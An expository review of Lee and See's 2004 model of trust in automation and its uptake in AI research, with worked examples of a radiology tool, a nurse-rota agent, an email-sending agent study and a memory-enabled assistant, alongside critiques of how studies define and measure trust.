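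The tool's stated purpose is to help radiologists look for lung nodules in adults. The designers did not intend it for children, for other diseases or for declaring an X-ray clear. They also explain that they set it to flag generously because missing a cancer is worse than checking a harmless shadow. Without that explanation, Nadia might take the false flags as a sign that the tool works badly and ignore it. The hospital's purpose matters too. If managers bought the tool so that radiologists could skip unflagged X-rays, they are using it in a way its designers ruled out.

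In training, Nadia practises on X-rays whose answers are known. They come from both kinds of machine and include correct flags, false flags and missed nodules. She reads each one alone, predicts whether the tool will flag it and then sees the result. The predictions matter because a lecture on bedside X-rays might teach her to repeat the tool's limits but not to recognise them in an image.

Her colleagues will also affect what she expects of the system. Word of one missed cancer can spread through the department in a day, while nobody mentions dozens of correct flags. Retraining should compare such stories with the system's current record, especially after an update that fixes the fault.

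If ward doctors can see the flags at night, before Nadia has read the X-rays, she also needs to know whether they treat an unflagged X-ray as clear. Lee and See call this meta trust, one person's trust that another person's trust in the automation is appropriate. They noted that research had not yet examined how trust develops in groups that share responsibility for automation.

To evaluate whether Nadia's trust fits the tool's performance, the hospital asks her how many of the next 100 nodules it will flag on each type of X-ray. Suppose she answers 90 for standing X-rays and 80 for bedside ones. Last year's rates were 92% and 60%, so she is almost right about standing X-rays but 20 points too high on bedside ones. She also underestimates the difference between the two, which is 32 points rather than 10. The designers might respond by making the bedside figures more prominent. If an update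 then improves the tool only on bedside X-rays, the hospital can ask her again to see whether only that estimate changes.

Good estimates don't guarantee good readings, so the hospital also needs to compare Nadia's accuracy with and without the tool. It should count separately how often she accepts a correct flag, rejects a wrong one and finds a nodule that the tool missed. It can't rely on results from pilots or soldiers, and none of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed was in medicine. Collecting enough evidence from ordinary work would be slow, since the tool missed only 12 nodules in 1,400 X-rays last year. The hospital would have to add old X-rays with known nodules to her list and tell her beforehand.

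## How AI research has used the model

Researchers who already studied automation ran most of the experiments on displays and training. The 2004 paper has since become a standard reference for researchers who study trust in chatbots, medical classifiers and coding tools. They have mainly borrowed its definition of trust, its vocabulary of calibration and its three bases of trust. Some quote the definition, some build a questionnaire or framework on the bases, and a few test one of the model's predictions.

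### How often researchers cite it

*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,156 articles published between 2000 and 2023 that measured people's trust in AI. Of these, 299 (25.9 per cent) cited Lee and See, more than cited any other work. A 2011 meta-analysis on trust in robots came second with 190, and Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's paper third with 168. The review excludes studies of automated machinery that doesn't learn, so the count leaves out much of the field Lee and See were writing for.

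Counting the papers that use Lee and See's definition of trust is more informative than counting citations, because a citation can be one of many in the same bracket. In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) reviewed 83 papers in which people made decisions with help from AI. Only 22 defined trust, and ten of those used Lee and See's definition. (The review's table and supplementary materials list nine.) Lee and See's definition was the most common, but it appeared in only about one in eight of the papers reviewed.

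Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared several disciplines and reported newer counts in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*.

| Review | Papers examined | Use of Lee and See |
|---|---|---|
| Benk and colleagues | 1,156 on trust in AI | 299 cite the paper |
| Vereschak and colleagues | 83 on AI-assisted decisions | 10 use the definition |
| Baltes and colleagues | 24 on human–computer interaction | 9 refer to the model |
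| Baltes and colleagues | 58 in software engineering | 1 uses the model |

Each review counted something different in a different set of papers, so the rows can't be read as a trend. The 24 papers on human–computer interaction, for example, came from the top results of a Google Scholar search, which may favour well-known work. In information systems, a neighbouring field closer to business research, Mayer's model is more common than Lee and See's.

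### Quoting the definition

*LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how readers judge research summaries, and *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), a study of Chinese middle-school students, both quote Lee and See's definition of trust in full when they review earlier work. Benk and colleagues found that articles often use influential works this way, to define trust in the introduction, and then don't discuss them again.

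Vereschak and colleagues adopted Lee and See's definition of trust because it treats trust as an attitude, includes a positive expectation and mentions vulnerability. Only three of the 11 definitions they found mentioned vulnerability. They conclude that experimenters have to give participants something to lose, and that a study without stakes measures confidence instead of trust.

The definition doesn't always have this effect. *LLM or Human?* distinguishes trust from reliance, but then lists "weight of advice" among the ways researchers have measured trust. Weight of advice measures reliance, since it is how far people move their answer towards the advice they receive. The study also rephrases trust as an attitude towards relying on a model's output, which is different from expecting the model to help. Owen expected the pump controller to help him, but he could have disliked relying on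 it because the settings took a minute to enter.

Some papers also drop parts of the definition. Lee and See wrote that the agent "will help achieve" a person's goals, but Vereschak and colleagues quote them as saying it "will achieve" them. A tenant can trust an assistant to help by drafting a letter to her landlord without expecting it to settle their dispute. Raees and Papangelis leave goals and vulnerability out of their paraphrase, so under their version someone with nothing at stake can trust an adviser as fully as a patient can trust a diagnosis.

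### Building on the three bases

Questionnaires are the most developed use of the model's three bases of trust: performance, process and purpose. Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, began with seven statements for each basis and had nine assessors check whether each statement fitted its basis. They then collected answers about several consumer products. For products people had used, such as phone navigation, they kept 11 statements, which fell into three groups that reflected the model. For products people had only heard about, such as highly automated cars, they kept 14 statements, which fell into two groups.

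It is plausible that people make fewer distinctions before they have tried a machine, because they have not seen how it performs. But the two sets of answers also concerned different products, and people may think about cars differently from navigation apps. Asking the same people about one product before and after they used it would be a better comparison.

Scales built on purpose, process and performance don't always measure the same beliefs under each heading. Cui and colleagues put predictability under performance, whereas Körber's questionnaire groups it with understandability, under process. A driver who finds her car unpredictable would therefore rate it lower on performance in Cui's questionnaire and lower on process in Körber's. Lee and See encouraged this confusion by treating predictability inconsistently.

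An earlier scale, by Chien and colleagues in 2014, changed the meaning of performance more drastically. They started with 110 questions, kept 59 and named one of the resulting factors "performance expectancy", the belief that a system will improve the operator's job performance. Cui and colleagues object that this leaves out whether the system is reliable or predictable. The factor also concerns the user's performance instead of the machine's, so a reliable spelling checker would score badly with someone who never makes spelling mistakes.

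### Testing a prediction

Researchers test the model far less often than they use it in other ways. Benk and colleagues read the 128 most-cited articles in their collection and found that 56 applied no theoretical model of trust. Another 38 added trust to an existing theory, usually one about why people adopt technology. Only six explicitly based their hypotheses about trust in AI on models of trust, and not all of those models were Lee and See's.

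In a 2020 experiment that drew partly on Lee and See, Zhang and colleagues predicted that people would calibrate their trust better if they could see an AI's confidence in each prediction or an explanation of it. They measured trust by how often participants agreed with the AI and how often they switched to its answer, which are both measures of reliance. The experiment could therefore show that information about capability improves reliance, as the model predicts, but not that it does so by changing people's attitude.

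Zhang's group credited the improved calibration in this experiment to the confidence scores and reported little benefit from the explanations, contrary to Benk and colleagues' account that the explanations improved calibration. Zhang's group also didn't relate their findings to Lee and See's theory in their discussion, so even this test did little to refine the model.

One reason for the shortage is that 88 of the 128 articles measured trust only once. With a single measurement, these studies could not have tested the feedback loop, in which trust changes what people do and the results then change their trust. The most-cited article, with 9,120 citations, introduced the explanation method LIME. It did not define trust and measured it partly by which of several classifiers people chose.

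Highly cited articles may not be typical, because many are cited for introducing a new tool. Specialists in automation have also tested parts of the model more often, as Gao and Lee did with data from the pasteurisation plant. Even so, AI researchers have tested the model remarkably little, given that a quarter of the field cites the paper.

### When the words change meaning

Lee and See (2004) treat a record of good results as evidence of performance, but some later authors put it under another heading. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) studied an AI agent that drafts architecture documents, which describe a software system's parts and the reasons for its design. Thirteen practitioners each spent half an hour producing a document with the agent and then gave an interview. One said the agent would have to produce accurate documents for four or five designs before they could trust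 it.

Klatt and colleagues use "process trust" to mean trust that people gain through repeated reliable use. Lee and See use "process" to mean how the agent works and whether its method suits the task, and the practitioner asked about neither. The mistake may come from the everyday meaning of the word, since earning trust is a process that takes time. It could mislead a manager, who might respond to low process trust by explaining how the agent finds its information when the staff want to see more finished documents.

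The meanings of performance and purpose shift as well. Some practitioners trusted the agent less when it had to guess about undocumented systems. Klatt and colleagues place this under performance, though the practitioners' reason was that the method didn't suit the case. They place the question of whether the recorded design is any good under purpose and call it a belief about integrity, but Cui and colleagues place integrity under process. Klatt and colleagues describe their mapping as an interpretation, not a validated coding.

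They also describe the wish for four or five good documents as "calibrated reliance" in Lee and See's sense. Waiting for evidence is sensible, but trust is calibrated only if it matches the agent's capability. An agent that gets 70 per cent of documents right, with independent errors, will get five in a row right about one time in six. A practitioner who then trusted it completely would be overtrusting it.

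Researchers have placed trust at different points in the chain from belief to behaviour. Lee and See use the word for an attitude, and Mayer's group use it for an intention. To avoid using one word for both, Wisniewski and colleagues call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness". Vereschak and colleagues use that phrase for a belief about the other party, which a person can hold without trusting them or risking anything. Treating the attitude and the belief as the same thing would leave no way to describe Owen and Ruth, who could share a belief about the controller and still trust it differently.

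Terms for behaviour, such as "compliance" and "reliance" from alarm research, are used no more consistently. Vereschak and colleagues define reliance as following a recommendation and compliance as asking for one. Later in the same review they swap the two, linking reliance to requests for advice and compliance to changing one's decision after receiving it. Anyone who pools results on "compliance" from several papers has to check what the participants did in each.

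Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, describe trust in automation as an attitude that determines how much people rely on it. This alters Lee and See's theory, which says only that trust guides reliance. Trust and reliance are weakly correlated, which is a good reason to keep Lee and See's wording.

### Trust as an acceptance rate

The review by Baltes and colleagues responds to research that treats trust in coding assistants, which suggest or write parts of a program, as adoption of the tool or as the share of its suggestions that developers accept. Several articles with co-authors from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon had done this. The share of accepted suggestions is a tempting measure because software companies can collect it automatically.

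To see how often researchers used "trust" loosely, Baltes and colleagues searched 2,670 papers published in leading software engineering journals and conferences from 2022 to 2024. The word appeared in the title or abstract of 58. Three of the 58 defined it, and one, by Noller and colleagues, used an established model, Lee and See's. Not all 58 were about AI. One concerned trust in open-source contributors, and in another, trust was a side issue. The result shows that software engineering researchers rarely explain what they mean by trust, but it doesn't give a rate for studies of AI assistants.

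Their objection to acceptance rates is sound in any case. A developer may accept code because she is short of time, and many developers use assistants whose accuracy they distrust. A high rate also doesn't show whether the code should have been accepted.

Software developers face a difficulty that Lee and See's pilots and plant operators seldom did. A bug may appear months after a developer accepts the code, and somebody else may then have to fix it. The developer can reasonably feel that she is risking little, while the company's risk stays the same or grows. Baltes and colleagues also describe "trust laundering", in which developers who have little trust in the assistant accept its code because they trust the later tests and reviews. If trust were measured by acceptance rate, this would be counted as trust in the assistant. Baltes and colleagues base both points on how software teams work,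 and their review has no data on how often either happens.

Baltes and colleagues recommend that researchers adopt an established model of trust, and show how to do this with Mayer's. They suggest Lee and See's model for projects concerned with calibration, and note that most people cite the paper for calibration, resolution and specificity rather than its wider account of context and trust. They say, somewhat loosely, that Lee and See expanded Mayer's model, although Lee and See drew on many sources. Baltes and colleagues also insist that trust is an attitude, which fits awkwardly with Mayer's definition of trust as a willingness.

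In their version of Mayer's model, acceptance rates can help developers judge the assistant's ability. They cite a study in which a dashboard showing developers their own rate helped them align their expectations with what the assistant could do. The rate is flawed evidence of ability because it records the developer's past choices. Someone who accepts nearly everything without reading will see a very high rate and may conclude that the assistant is excellent.

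### Official guidance

The model's influence on official guidance is harder to find. The closest candidate is a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Stanton and Jensen's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It reviews research on trust in people and in automation, then proposes that a user's trust in an AI system depends on the user's general readiness to trust and on how trustworthy the system seems to that user. Both factors follow Mayer's model, which Stanton and Jensen call the most widely referenced work on trust. Like Lee and See, they separate a system's trustworthiness from the user's trust in it, but Mayer's group had already made that distinction, so it is not evidence of Lee and See's influence.

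NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023 and now keeps the page about it for historical purposes. NIST also planned to study whether two questionnaires written for automation, one of them Jian's, work for people who use AI. That study would bring automation research into official work on AI, but Jian's scale doesn't rest on Lee and See's theory. NIST's current research on how people use AI appears under the title *Human-Centered SI*, because an executive order of September 2026 replaced "AI" with "super intelligence".

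In Lee and See's terms, guidelines on "trustworthy AI" are mainly about making automation deserve trust. The European Union's 2019 guidelines, for example, include requirements for technical robustness, safety, transparency and accountability. Li and colleagues argue that such documents set requirements for developers but contain too little about how users come to trust a system. A hospital could buy a scanning tool that met every requirement, and Nadia might still trust it too much on bedside X-rays.

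## The objection that calibrated trust is the wrong goal

Many of the AI researchers who borrowed from the 2004 model made calibrated trust their goal. John Lee has since questioned that goal. In a review published online in 2021 and in print in 2023, he and Erin Chiou of Arizona State University argued that designers of more capable automation should support a continuing process of trusting, rather than try to maximise or calibrate trust. Designers would do this by building automation that responds well to the people it works with.

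### The argument

Chiou and John Lee start from how researchers have studied trust. In a typical experiment, they say, one person supervises a machine, judges how well it works and decides whether to rely on it. The machine behaves the same way whatever the person thinks of it. This accurately describes most experiments on the 2004 model, including the pasteurisation studies, in which trust affected whether operators used the controllers but not how the controllers worked. It describes the model itself less well, because the model lets capability vary with the situation and includes the user's organisation.

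They then point out that automation has become more capable and interactive and that organisations have flattened their hierarchies, so a person may work alongside a machine instead of supervising it. The machine's behaviour can then affect how well people cooperate and how well the whole organisation copes with surprises, and both can go badly even when one worker judges the machine's reliability accurately.

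Chiou and John Lee conclude that design should focus on the exchange between person and machine. But their premises show only that calibrated trust isn't enough. To show that it is the wrong goal, they would need cases where pursuing it does harm or where it gives no useful guidance. There is also little direct evidence for their claims about whole organisations. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), which is favourable to their argument, found no studies of people dealing with several AI systems in real life.

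Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, want designers to aim for responsivity, which they define as a machine's ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations, given the goals at stake. A warning is responsive in this sense if it appears when a request exceeds the machine's limits, rather than in the terms of use. Showing the warning at that point also helps calibrate trust, so the two approaches often agree. They differ most when the person's goals differ from the machine's.

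### A rota that Grace cannot refuse

Suppose Grace's hospital introduces an AI agent that draws up the nurses' rota. Each week it has to cover a Tuesday and a Thursday evening with Grace and one temporary nurse. The temporary nurse costs £340 on Tuesdays and £300 on Thursdays, so the agent gives Grace the Tuesday shift and saves £40. Grace would happily work Thursdays, but she wants Tuesdays free to look after her father.

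A designer who wanted to calibrate Grace's trust would show her the agent's record, explain that it considers only cover and cost, and tell her that she will get a Tuesday off about one week in eight. Grace comes to expect exactly that. Her low trust is calibrated, because capability depends on the user's goals and the agent serves hers badly. The usual advice would be to rely on the agent less, but her manager requires her to follow the rota. She can only put up with it, arrange private swaps or call in sick. Over eight weeks the agent saves £280 by giving her seven Tuesday shifts, which is less than the extra £350 for a single last-minute replacement.

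Chiou and John Lee's framework has four elements, which Mengyao Li (2023), in *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*, describes in turn. Applied to the rota, they suggest changing what the agent does as well as what it tells Grace:

| Element | What it covers | A more responsive rota |
|---|---|---|
| Decision situation | How choices, incentives and possibly competing goals depend on each other | Treat Grace's evening as a goal to weigh against the £40 |
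| Semiotics | The information that each side conveys | Show Grace the cost, and let her mark the evenings that matter |
| Interaction sequence | Whether the two sides decide together, in turn or freely | Ask for her needs before publishing the rota |
| Strategy | The actions that can lead to cooperation | Offer two free Tuesdays a month for one Saturday night |

If Grace's Saturday shift saves the hospital £100 on temporary staff, the last offer leaves both sides better off, because freeing two Tuesdays costs only £80. Most of Lee and See's advice on displays falls under semiotics. A display could show Grace all these figures and still give her no way to propose the exchange.

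Li describes a real planner with a similar fault. In 2002 NASA worked on an AI planner that could produce the best schedule for a day's activities at the press of a button. The mission nearly dropped the optimising engine because people found its plans hard to change and check. Better information might have made the plans easier to check, but people also needed to be able to change them.

Responsivity doesn't settle every conflict. If Grace can't work Saturdays, someone has to decide whether her evening is worth £40 to the hospital, which is a question of fairness at work. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* makes the related point that more responsive automation requires researchers to study human values, social norms and conflicts.

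### Cooperation in a simulated hospital

Some of the evidence that people respond to a machine's cooperativeness comes from a forerunner of the framework, *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (Chiou, 2016), a dissertation that John Lee supervised. Participants assigned staff and patients to rooms in a simulated hospital, while an automated agent ran the hospital next door. Each hospital had six rooms but only three nurses, and every patient needed a nurse. One hospital was busy while the other was quiet, so the two could treat more patients by lending each other staff.

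In the first two experiments, with 36 people each, participants and agents could request staff from each other and accept or refuse requests. A cooperative agent accepted every request it could fill when it had one or two patients waiting, and half when it had five or six. A less cooperative agent accepted half when it had one or two patients waiting and none when it had five or six. It also requested staff without checking whether the participant had any to spare. People lent more staff to the cooperative agent, and the two hospitals together treated more patients when the agent was cooperative.

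The higher joint score is partly a result of the design, since the cooperative agent would have lent more staff whatever the participants did. The change in how much the participants themselves lent is better evidence. It suggests that an agent's behaviour can influence how people treat it. Measuring only the agent's reliability could miss this effect.

In a later experiment, 50 people could give staff to the agent but not request any. The two sides exchanged more staff than under the earlier rules, and their joint scores were higher. But participants returned staff more readily to the less cooperative agent, often when their own hospital was busy and should have kept them. Chiou suggests that people did not notice the cooperative agent's restraint. If so, Grace may give a rota agent little credit for not bothering her unnecessarily.

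### Responsive but unreliable

Chiou and John Lee suggest that responsivity and the ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more than reliability for improving future systems. But suppose the rota agent answers Grace within seconds and agrees to the exchange, then cancels one in five of her free Tuesdays because it can't find a temporary nurse. Before she buys a train ticket to her father's town, she needs to know that its promises hold only 80 per cent of the time. If its prompt, considerate replies lead her to expect 95 per cent, she trusts it too much.

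People also think about competence when they decide whether to cooperate. One of Chiou's participants put their own patients first even when the neighbouring hospital was struggling, because they doubted that the agent would use extra staff properly. When she asked participants what they thought of the agent, about 13 mentioned its capability. She left open how cooperativeness and competence are related, and suggested that cooperativeness may help less when the risks are high.

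The rota therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one Chiou and John Lee draw. Calibration was insufficient because Grace could predict the agent accurately but had no influence over it. Once she gained some influence, she needed calibrated trust to decide whether to accept its offers. Chiou and Jessica Lee's position is closer to this one. They accept that people need the right information at the right time, and argue only that information won't be enough in the long run.

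### Measuring responsivity

Critics can fairly object that trust and capability don't share a scale, but responsivity has no established scale at all. Chiou and Jessica Lee knew of no instrument for measuring it in people's work with machines, so they began to develop one. Experts on their team listed 15 issues that might affect an operator's trust and grouped them under five criteria:

- ability, including the resources to do the task and timely warnings when they are lacking
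- attention to the person's needs and preferences
- collaboration, with a clear division of work
- awareness of the context
- priority for shared goals, even over the person's own

The team searched the literature, found 2,981 titles and selected 315 for full review. They report substantial support for each criterion, but had not yet turned the criteria into a scoring rubric and tested it on people. The team also drew up the list from their own expertise, so studies supporting each criterion don't show that the five belong together as one quality.

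Including ability partly answers the objection about unreliable machines, because an agent that kept breaking its promises should score lower. But evaluators would then have to measure capability anyway. Two of the criteria also conflict in the rota case, where giving Grace her Tuesday respects her preferences but refusing puts the hospital's goal first. A single score would depend on how the evaluator weighted the two criteria, and on who had decided that saving £40 was a shared goal.

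A narrower test might work better. The hospital could send the agent 100 invented requests, 50 that it could grant easily and 50 that would leave a ward short of staff if granted. An agent that granted 45 of the easy requests and five of the harmful ones would be responding to the situation, whereas one that granted 45 of each would merely be agreeable. Managers would still have to decide which requests were harmful, but they could do so before seeing the agent's answers.

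### An agent that sends the email

General-purpose AI agents make these questions more pressing because they can act on a person's behalf in many different ways. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, browse the web and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used a comparable agent. In sessions of about 45 minutes, they gave it five everyday tasks with invented documents and a test email account. After each task they rated it from 1 to 5 on seven questions, including these three:

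| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted the agent to ask first far more for the email than for any other task. They also trusted the agent significantly less on the email than on every other task except the schedule. All 20 commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, though most still thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret," in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit approval.

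The agent had followed its instructions, which were to write the email and send it. One student acknowledged having told it to send the message but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Knowing the agent's accuracy would not have given the student that review. In Chiou and John Lee's terms, the fault lay in the sequence, because the agent sent the email before the student could judge it. Information about process could also have helped, though. A student who knew that this agent sends messages without a preview could have asked for a draft.

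Pochampally and colleagues think the reaction came more from the email being irreversible and visible to someone else than from high stakes, but they acknowledge that their design can't separate these influences. They also classed the assignment check as irreversible, although the agent only advised on which file to submit and left the submission to the student. The simplest reading is that students wanted more control when the agent acted than when it gave advice. The email also had the lowest success rating, so doubts about quality may explain some of the lost trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with one agent that happened to send the email without a preview.

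The study also concludes that students calibrated their trust to each task, but it can't show this because it didn't independently measure how capable the agent was at each one. It does show that students' trust differed between tasks, which Lee and See call functional specificity. That part of the 2004 model applies to agents without change.

### An assistant that changes with its user

Many assistants also remember earlier conversations. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, argue that research on trust in automation misses how people and these assistants influence each other. By the 500th conversation, a user is responding partly to a version of the assistant that her own behaviour has helped create. Their paper offers a framework and no new data, so it doesn't show how large this influence is.

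Suppose Helen asks her assistant 100 questions about her lease, and it gets 20 wrong. It hedges on 12 of the wrong answers and eight of the right ones. She checks whatever it hedges on, so only eight errors get past her. But she finds the hedging tiresome and asks for plain answers, which the assistant gives her from then on. It is still right 80 per cent of the time, and that is still her estimate, so her overall trust remains perfectly calibrated. Yet she now accepts all 20 errors. By following her preference, the assistant removed the hedges she needed to catch errors, which is a good reason to treat needs and preferences separately when measuring responsivity.

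The 2004 model can already describe much of this. Lee and See define trust in terms of a person's goals, so a conflict of goals, in their terms a problem of purpose, is a reason for Grace to trust the rota agent less. Li used the same basis to design a space-exploration game in which an AI teammate could lose a player's trust through poor performance or conflicting aims. The model's feedback loop also lets trust change with experience. John Lee still models levels of trust, as in the simulation of teams by Renata and Lee.

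In Lee and See's 2004 feedback loop, a person's reliance on the automation changes what she can observe about it but doesn't change the automation itself. An assistant with a memory can adapt when a user rejects its answers, so the loop needs another link, from the user's actions to the assistant's behavior. Researchers could test that link by giving two groups the same assistant for several weeks, with its memory switched on for only one group, and comparing how often each group accepts wrong answers.
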